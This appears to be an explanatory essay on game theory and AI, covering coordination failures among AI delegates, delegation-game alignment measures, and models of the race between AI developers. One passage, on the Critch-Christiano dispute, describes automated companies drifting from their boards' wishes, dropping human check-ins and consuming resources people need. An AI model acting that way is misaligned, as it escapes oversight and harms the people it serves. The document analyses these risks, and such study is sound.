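The dilemma has become a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. Unlike a hunter who goes after stag alone, a rower who submits the matching program loses nothing if the other man doesn't, so the good equilibrium requires very little trust. But the rowers must agree on the program's exact wording, because if they wrote matching programs in different words, both would rest. Modern AI systems are also harder to inspect, because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Confirming that two systems are identical is easier than working out what a different one will do.

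Delegates might instead hand the decision to a common intermediary. According to *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026), an intermediary that can organise punishment can sustain any mixture of outcomes in which each player gets at least what that player could guarantee against hostile opponents. Each tired rower can guarantee 2 by resting, so the intermediary could get both to row, but it could also keep both resting. More power to coordinate makes better outcomes possible but doesn't determine which outcome occurs. It can also harm outsiders, as when competing firms use the same platform to keep prices high.

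Speed also has mixed effects on coordination. When the tired rowers meet repeatedly, conditional rowing is an equilibrium if the chance of another trip is at least one in two. AI delegates that deal with each other hundreds of times a day have much more future business to protect than operators who meet once a year, so cooperation may be easier to sustain. But many banks survived historical runs only because their owners or other banks had time to find money while depositors were still queuing. They would not have that time if every depositor's assistant could withdraw within a second.

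### Serving the operator and serving everyone

An AI system that serves its operator perfectly can still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Externalities account for the difference between the two.

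Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind, the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. They read Christiano's definition of alignment as a definition of direct alignment, since an operator may want something that does great harm to others.

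As a benchmark, they imagine a society that has complete, consistent preferences and that builds, runs and fully controls the AI. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment, with society as the operator. They regard this benchmark as unattainable because many people's rankings generally can't be combined satisfactorily into one consistent ranking. They suggest aligning AI with the choices nearly everyone agrees on and leaving the rest to governance.

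This benchmark treats society as a single optimiser, so it removes coordination failures as well as externalities. Aligning each system with society separately would remove only the externalities. Sixteen socially aligned AI systems could still get stuck at effort 1 in the students' game, just as players who shared their payoffs could. This is because a coordination failure depends on what the systems expect of each other, which aligning each system's goals does not settle.

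### Measuring control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) treats alignment with operators and cooperation among AI agents as separate problems within one model. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. In the paper's opening example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beach road. The cars' objectives differ from their passengers' preferences.

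| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. If an engineer gives the cars their passengers' payoffs, it becomes an equilibrium for the first car to take the beach road and the second the autobahn, which is best for both passengers. The reverse gives each passenger only 3, but it is also an equilibrium because neither passenger gains if only their own car switches. This bad equilibrium is fragile, since neither passenger would lose from that switch, but perfect obedience does not rule it out.

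The model has four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How near an agent comes to its best response, given what the others do |
| Collective | How closely the agents' preferences match each other's | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the highest average payoff |

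Sourbut and colleagues measure individual alignment by putting the two sets of payoffs on a common scale and subtracting half the distance between them from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. An agent's individual capability is 0.9 if it gains at least 90 per cent of the difference between its worst and best available payoffs. Collective capability covers anything that helps agents do better together, including communication, commitments and institutions.

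Almost all welfare can be lost even when every AI system is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its operator, and even in a game with only one equilibrium. Suppose two such systems get 99 each for their operators if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each system does better for its operator by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each operator gets 1 instead of 99.

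Agents that want nearly the same thing can still end up with a bad outcome. Suppose two delegates each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the delegate who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Both want the numbers to be high. But if both name 100, either can get 101 by naming 99 instead, and the same incentive to undercut exists whenever both name the same number above 2. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in games with a single equilibrium, the agents' preferences can be arbitrarily close to identical while the loss approaches the maximum. They mention equilibrium selection as a more obvious reason why shared preferences may not be enough.

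Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best achievable:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, m̂ᵢ measures how strong its principal's preferences are, and K is a constant. The first term is therefore the loss from agents whose preferences differ from their principals'. The agents' average payoff is w* at best, w₀ in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε in the worst outcome they could settle on if they make mistakes. CC is their collective capability. r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals', and R corrects for differences in scale between agents.

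If every agent has exactly its principal's payoffs and makes no mistakes, the first term disappears, w_ε equals w₀, r is 1 and R is 0. What remains is

loss ≤ (1 − CC)(w* − w₀).

Perfect service thus leaves unsolved whatever part of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents can't close by working together. The formula doesn't distinguish a dilemma from a coordination failure. In both rowing games, w₀ is 2 and w* is 3, so the possible loss is the same, although the remedies differ.

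Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, using 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit became less precise. In a further test on 100 random games, alignment was much easier to estimate from the agents' behaviour than capability was. Random payoffs may not resemble the games that AI systems will actually play, so these experiments are better evidence for the theory than for the size of the problem.

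### The dispute between Critch and Christiano

Researchers disagree about how dangerous the remaining problem is. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) imagines companies adopting AI management software because those that don't fall behind. They gradually remove people from their decisions, until automated companies trade mostly with each other and use up resources that humans need to survive. Critch varies whether AI replaces managers or engineers first, and whether banks lose business or automate, to argue that competitive pressure can produce the same result whoever carries out each step. On this view, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not prevent it.

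Paul Christiano replied that the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because software that served a company's shareholders would keep giving them something they valued. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a board tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement. Christiano thought that software that keeps a board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

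Christiano is right that not every AI in this scenario serves its operator perfectly, since the boards accept worse service to keep up with their rivals. But that is compatible with Critch's explanation of why they accept it, and better alignment methods would not necessarily remove the pressure to keep up. They would help by making good service easier to provide, as Critch conceded.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much a company would lose by continuing to look after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He estimated that a group reinvesting 95 per cent of its income, when the average was 99 per cent, would lose about half its share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss of only about a third. Critch thought that the advantage of ignoring human values could be much larger early on, when companies were competing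 to automate first.

Christiano also expected coordination among aligned AI systems to be much like coordination among people. He concluded that studying existing institutions was generally more useful than special research on groups of AI agents. The delegate argument supports this comparison as long as AI delegates have no new actions. But the comparison is not very reassuring, because people often fail to coordinate. Critch thought new technology could change how people commit to agreements, and pointed to smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

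Others in the same discussion argued that aligned AI could help solve the problem. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people could ask it to design more cooperative successors, and that an AI would have reason to become cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its peers would do the same. The matching program shows how this could work, since a player who submits it is no worse off if nobody else does. Carl Shulman added that most of the world's economic and military power belongs to a few governments, few enough to bargain with each other, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of an approaching catastrophe. But he expected the more important coordination problems to come earlier, among the people developing AI, who would not yet have such advisers.

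In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct this century because two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology. This is a personal judgement, and neither the delegate argument nor the theory of delegation games implies a particular figure.

Critch's examples also have different structures. He compares the processes he describes to a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade everybody to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave. This is an assurance game, so a convincing suggestion is enough to change the outcome. But if each company gains by automating no matter what its rivals do, as his production web story suggests, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and persuading them all at once would not be enough.

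### Is the problem invisible to alignment research?

A decision process with fixed transition probabilities can't represent a choice between equilibria, but researchers who use such a model may know very well what it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned the coordination problem and the case of several humans in the paper that introduced their method. Christiano made his definition narrow on purpose. Littman had described Markov games more than two decades before either of them, and researchers have since built a large field around agents that learn together.

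The more plausible criticism concerns where researchers direct their effort. Critch complained that almost none of the people doing technical work on extinction risk also did technical work on group behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the existing work on cooperation but consider it peripheral to how companies build their main models. They point out that even tests in which an AI deals with others usually script the others' behaviour. If a test scripts the other depositor to always wait, no number of repetitions will show whether an assistant would join a bank run. They propose tests in which the other parties adapt to the system. Such tests would have to specify how those parties adapt and which equilibrium the test is meant to measure.

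The case for single-principal research is still strong, because principals who reach an agreement need AI systems that will carry it out. If two governments agree to limit what their AI systems do, and the systems ignore their instructions, the agreement is worthless even if both governments are sincere. Small errors can also have large effects in a group. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, slight departures from best responses can reduce everyone's payoff from the ideal to almost the worst possible.

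Disobedience can occasionally help, as it would if both tired men's delegates insisted on rowing, but nobody could count on delegates to err in helpful ways. LaCroix regards alignment as fundamentally a problem of governance, and presents that view as a complement to technical work rather than a replacement for it.

Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that a single well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting ones, which could race, collude or deadlock. They accept that groups of AI systems can fail in these ways, but reply that a single system would still have to operate among people, institutions and other software. It would avoid coordination failures only if it controlled all their choices too, which requires much more than serving its operator well.

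## Is the race between AI developers a coordination failure?

Public commentary usually treats the race to build more powerful AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like everyone to slow down, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on AI would be extremely unstable because the temptation to break out would be too great. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that the race is an assurance game if a disaster is likely enough and bad enough. Developers who trusted each other would then have no reason to race, and an agreement would need verification more than punishment.

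### How likely and how bad a disaster has to be

In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. The first to succeed gains a decisive advantage, and the other side loses as much as the winner gains. The winner may also lose control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both sides. If both build, each is equally likely to succeed first. If neither builds, nothing changes.

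Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and disaster is worth −9 to each side.

| Who builds | Your payoff if the risk of disaster is 5% | Your payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both sides | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the other side | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides build and get −0.45 when both would prefer the 0 they would get by pausing together. At a risk of 20 per cent, each side does best by doing what the other does, so this is an assurance game.

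The game switches between an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma at the risk of disaster where building alone is worth nothing, which here is 10 per cent. This threshold would be 1 per cent if disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if it were only as bad as winning is good. The payoff from losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a side that builds alone can't lose the race. A government's fear of losing to a rival therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, however strong that fear is.

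How much the sides have to trust each other depends on the risk and on how bad losing is. With the payoffs above and a risk of 20 per cent, a side should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to pause too. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would be 62 per cent. With the original payoffs but a risk of 12 per cent, just above the crossover, it would be 81 per cent. The essay shows that a pause can be an equilibrium at fairly low levels of risk, but near the crossover two nervous governments would probably not choose it.

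One reader of the essay objected that leaders may not weigh the outcomes this way. For someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, a long pause could mean dying of old age. That makes a pause less attractive and raises the level of risk at which the race stops being a dilemma.

### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, study a race of several rounds between two players acting as companies. In each round, each player chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earns 1 for the round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

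The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players share it. Only a winner or joint winner can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is p times the fraction of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

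Suppose for now that each player either always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe.

| Your choice against the other player's | Your expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p) |
| Unsafe against Safe | (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p) |
| Safe against Unsafe | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |

Two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones if 68(1 − p) > 59, which means p is below 0.132. Against a Safe rival, playing Unsafe is better than playing Safe if 121.6(1 − p) > 59, which means p is below 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, playing Unsafe is better if 68(1 − p) > 5.4, which means p is below 0.921.

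When p is below 0.132, both players choose Unsafe and are better off than if both chose Safe. Between 0.132 and 0.515, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each chooses Unsafe whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both chose Safe. Between 0.515 and 0.921, there are two equilibria, and if both players choose Unsafe, they are in a coordination failure. Above 0.921, Safe is the better choice whatever the other player does.

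Within the range that has two equilibria, the confidence a player needs before choosing Safe varies widely. At p = 0.6, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the other will. At p = 0.9, a 3 per cent chance is enough, because a player who chooses Unsafe expects to gain so little even by winning.

### When players can react

When each player in a race sees what the other did last, a fixed choice between Safe and Unsafe describes their behavior poorly. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

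Always choosing Safe is then never an equilibrium. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with p = 0.6, this player has only a 7 per cent chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 103, compared with 59 from always choosing Safe.

Mutual Unsafe play also becomes harder to sustain at high risk, because a player can gain by staying behind. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind. This player gets no prize but can't suffer a setback, and so expects 16.6, which is more than the 68(1 − p) expected from mutual Unsafe play when p is above 0.756.

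Among these four strategies, Fernández Domingos and Han find that only the two that open with Unsafe are in equilibrium when p is 0.1 or 0.6. At 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and copy each other. Their payoffs imply that a safe and an unsafe equilibrium can coexist only when p is between about 0.65 and 0.76, a much narrower range than without copying. Conditional cooperation turned a dilemma into an assurance game for Skyrms's tired rowers. It works less well here at p = 0.6 because a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize, and the race may end before an overtaken player can catch up.

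### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han ran this race online with pairs of volunteers, who were paid £2 per 100 points. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, with the maximum risk, p, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They had preregistered the hypotheses that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that people's choices between gambles in an earlier task would predict how often they chose Unsafe.

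The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent risk. A group added later, with 10 per cent risk, chose it 64 per cent of the time. Payoffs do not easily explain the choices at 90 per cent risk, where two players who always choose Unsafe expect 6.8 each and two who always choose Safe expect 59 each. The researchers' model of how strategies spread fitted the data best when payoffs had very little influence on which strategies players adopted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about equilibrium selection, and none of the three risk levels was in the narrow range where reacting players have both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium.

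In exploratory analyses, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Some of this association may simply reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

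The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Among players who had just chosen Safe, being behind predicted more Unsafe choices, but this result was significant only when the analysis controlled for players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate linked being behind to fewer Unsafe choices.

If people really do copy a rival's unsafe choices, their choices are strategic complements, though that alone doesn't imply a second equilibrium.

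### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people.

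The models also responded to different things. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely predicted the choices of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on the model's position in the race. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. A group of AI delegates could therefore race or hold back depending on which company's model their principals had chosen, even with identical payoffs.

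Instructions made an even larger difference. When Pham and colleagues described the executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Reading these choices as considered strategies would be a mistake. When Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in their main comparison. In another check, showing a model its immediate payoffs raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game had not changed. The experiment is better evidence that AI delegates differ from each other than of the way capable delegates would race.

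### Racing and pacing

Real developers can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and they can respond when a rival does so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and institutions raise the safety threshold, which is the level of capability that the world can handle without risk, at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1.

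A disaster can happen at any moment when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and only then. It would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur, and it may rise as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A firm that races develops at speed 1, while one that paces keeps to speed g so that its capability never exceeds what safety work can match.

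A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both firms advance at the same speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β times that speed.

Suppose both firms start at the safety threshold, and disaster has a constant hazard rate λ whenever either firm is above it. Racing instead of pacing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) but exposes them to this hazard. Racing is therefore better for both if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).

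Suppose that a firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α. This threshold is higher than when both firms slow down together, because a firm that slows alone doesn't benefit from its rival's restraint. When λ is between the two thresholds, each firm wants to race if its rival always races, although both would be better off pacing.

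| Hazard λ | Equilibria | Best plan for one owner of both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Race |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing | Pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Pace |

When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and firms discount future profits at rate 3. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Starting from the threshold, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of its initial profit rate from pacing and about 0.345 from racing. But if a firm that is slightly ahead slows down temporarily while its rival never does, it gets only 0.340, so it races.

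Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in this example, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, the only equilibrium would change from racing to pacing. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard grows during a race, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages.

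Pacing may also become impossible if firms wait too long. When capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, firms that pause lose growth for a long time while existing systems remain dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms far enough above the threshold race even under strategies that would have led them to pace from a safer starting point.

### What one owner of both firms would do

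The last column of the table describes a single owner who keeps the two firms level. This owner is a lone optimiser who compares joint racing with joint pacing. In the middle range, the owner would pace, while separate firms might pace or race. If they race, it is a coordination failure in Cooper and John's sense.

When the hazard is low, a single owner of all the firms would race too, so a merger would not slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms discount the future heavily enough, no other plan would earn them more in total than racing, so they aren't failing to coordinate. The same is true of Fernández Domingos and Han's players when p is below 0.132. The race could still be terrible for everyone else, because the firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Better coordination between the firms would not correct this externality on outsiders.

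The table contains no prisoner's dilemma, even though the firms are tempted to overtake each other, because each firm immediately sees its rival speed up and can respond by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under fairly general conditions, permanent pacing is sustainable exactly when both firms prefer it to permanent racing, as long as the hazard is not too high for racing to be a credible threat.

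### Hidden progress

That result depends on firms being able to see each other's progress, but developers often have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm's lead is too large to close.

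Racing by both firms is an equilibrium whatever the delay. Pacing fails at a low hazard no matter how short the delay is, and at a high enough hazard it holds for any delay. In between, pacing holds only up to some maximum delay. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and α, β, g and the discount rate are as in the earlier example. Pacing then fails only if the delay lets a secret racer build a lead that would raise its profits by more than 84 per cent. If the hazard is 0.7, the threshold is 22 per cent.

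If the firms take longer to respond to each other, they face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that they both pace themselves, but each would gain by cheating even if it fully trusted the other. Whether the race is a dilemma or an assurance game therefore depends partly on how quickly developers can detect and answer each other's moves, and partly on how dangerous AI is. Outside inspection of unreleased models could turn the dilemma into an assurance game by speeding up detection, even if it made the models no safer.

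### When the same disaster hits everyone

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a setback hurts only the winner. Suppose instead that an Unsafe winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings. For any risk p below 1, a Safe player facing an Unsafe one would then expect 5.4(1 − p), less than the 68(1 − p) from also choosing Unsafe. If players can't react to each other, racing would therefore be an equilibrium at all these levels, and there would no longer be a range of risk in which Safe is always the better choice.

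Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases a whole theory of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, on this effect. Two countries each decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. It costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both countries lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

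first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected harm from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. A country that would otherwise come second prefers to deploy first whenever πV is more than I, however large D is. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, each country rushes to deploy once V exceeds 20, although the first to deploy expects a loss until V exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" and points out that it widens as D increases.

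This result depends on what each country expects the other to do. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy by default, so neither country can choose an outcome in which nobody deploys. If both can hold back and get 0 each, the same payoffs produce an assurance game. When V is 60, a country that deploys alone gets −30 and one that comes second gets −50. If both try to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, each expects −40. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

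This one-off game has two equilibria for every value of V in the suicide region. Tan is right that a larger D doesn't discourage a country that is sure its rival will deploy, but it does widen the range of V in which a country that trusts its rival not to deploy would also hold back. When V is between 120 and 220, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 220, deployment becomes worth its expected cost to the two countries together. Tan discusses a 2025 study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, who model the decision before the race begins and find that mutual restraint is stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

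Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. Suppose each country thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 but its rival's only with probability 0.4. Coming second now means a loss of 60 instead of 50, and each country would rather deploy first at any positive value of V. When V is 60, holding back together is still an equilibrium, but each country now needs to be 33 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, up from 25 per cent.

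### Races driven by externalities

Several other models produce dangerous races without a second equilibrium. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early one. Each team chooses once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and a larger reward for finishing first weakens its incentive to be careful.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect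 a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

According to the same account, if one firm could credibly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, which might leave all of them better off. This is strategic complementarity, but it doesn't imply that a slow race is a second equilibrium, because without the commitment the first firm would be tempted to speed up again.

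*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure what drives the race. A lab that speeds up creates two externalities. It improves its chance of winning the commercial prize at its rivals' expense, and it adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share, while counting only its own part of that loss.

In Gan's main scenario, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. The rule has to bind all of them, because each would gain by speeding up. If only one lab adopts it, the others slow down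 only part of the way.

To compare the two externalities, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. The labs discount the future by 0.25 per cent a month, so if they acted together they would accept a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 per cent. A lab that bears only a third of the hazard requires a cut three times as large, or 0.75 per cent. But the labs in the scenario race so fast that they must be turning down delays that would cut the hazard by up to 8.3 per cent. Gan attributes the gap between 0.75 and 8.3 per cent to the contest for the prize.

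Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the shared-hazard externality closes less of the gap, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the hazard as a lab that counts all of it. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

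These percentages are limited evidence because Gan assumed how fast the labs race and then set the strength of the contest to match. If real labs move fast because they think a catastrophe is unlikely, he would be wrongly attributing their speed to the prize. The scenario's timings and risks also come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations rather than estimates.

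Labs in Gan's model also can't respond to one another during the race, since each chooses one research share and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can punish a rival that speeds up, which makes pacing stable. This is partly why the two models lead to different conclusions about whether labs could sustain a slower pace by themselves. Real labs fall somewhere between the two, because they can change course but can't see everything their rivals are doing.

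### More than two players who may not agree

Most of these models have two identical players who know all the payoffs. The boundaries between the games are exact only because everyone in the model agrees on the chance of disaster. Actual developers can't measure that chance the way a bank examiner measures bad loans, and they describe it differently. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put it at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero.

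Adding players makes restraint harder. In the essay's game with a 20 per cent risk, a side needs to be at least 44 per cent sure that its one rival will pause before pausing itself. If there are instead five rivals who decide independently, and it takes only one of them building to do as much damage as before, a developer has to be 85 per cent sure of each to be 44 per cent sure that all five will pause. Large groups of students failed to coordinate on the highest effort for the same reason.

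Disagreement about the risk can remove the good equilibrium. Suppose one side believes the chance of disaster is 5 per cent and the other believes it is 20 per cent, with the same payoffs as before. The less worried side builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. The more worried side would pause if its rival did, but it knows its rival will build, and it prefers −1.80 from building to −2.60 from being left behind. Both therefore build. The more worried side can't change this by promising to pause, because the other side would build even if it believed the promise. Evidence that convinced the less worried side that the risk was 20 per cent would turn the race into an assurance game.

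## Which conflicts among users and their AI agents have this structure?

To tell whether a conflict over AI systems is a coordination failure, it is usually enough to ask who decides, whether one party's action changes another's best response, and whether a better outcome would hold once everyone had reached it. If nobody's best response depends on what the others do, there is only one equilibrium, barring ties.

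| Who decides, and what would hold | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|
| One decision-maker sets everything that matters | How to weigh people's interests against each other |
| Several parties decide, and someone would gain by leaving the better outcome | A prisoner's dilemma or another externality |
| Several parties decide, and both the better and the worse outcome would hold | An assurance game, and a coordination failure if they are in the worse outcome |
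| Several parties decide, and only the better outcome would hold | A mistake that better planning could correct |

A small change in costs can move a conflict from one row to another. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents work on a shared task, and each either makes a costly query or relies on the information it already has. These are the payoffs when a query costs 0.10.

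| Query cost 0.10 | Other queries | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You query | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| You don't | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Both agents querying is an equilibrium, and so is neither querying. An agent should query only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will. If a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both queried, but each would gain by letting the other query alone. If a query costs more than 0.30, they do best if neither queries.

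### One system with many users

Suppose Ann and Bob share a home assistant that controls the heating. Ann wants 21 degrees and Bob wants 23. If the assistant knows this, it can set 22 or favour whoever pays the bill. Somebody has to choose how to weigh their wishes, and may choose unfairly, but Ann and Bob have no decisions to make, so there is no game between them. The same is true of LaCroix's example of a predictive policing system trained on biased arrest records. The communities it affects most are the least able to correct it. They suffer an externality, but they can't be in a coordination failure with the police department because they control nothing in the system.

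The heating becomes a game when the assistant has to ask people what they want. Suppose it accepts requests between 18 and 24 degrees and sets the average. Ann wants 21 and Bob wants 23. If Ann asks for 21, Bob asks for 24 to pull the average up. Ann then does best to ask for 18, which brings the average back to 21. Bob would now need to ask for 28 to get 23, but he can't go above 24. This is the only equilibrium, and Ann gets the temperature she wants because Bob reaches his limit first. Each person's best request falls as the other's rises, which is the opposite of complementarity. The result may be unfair to Bob, but no other temperature would suit both of them better.

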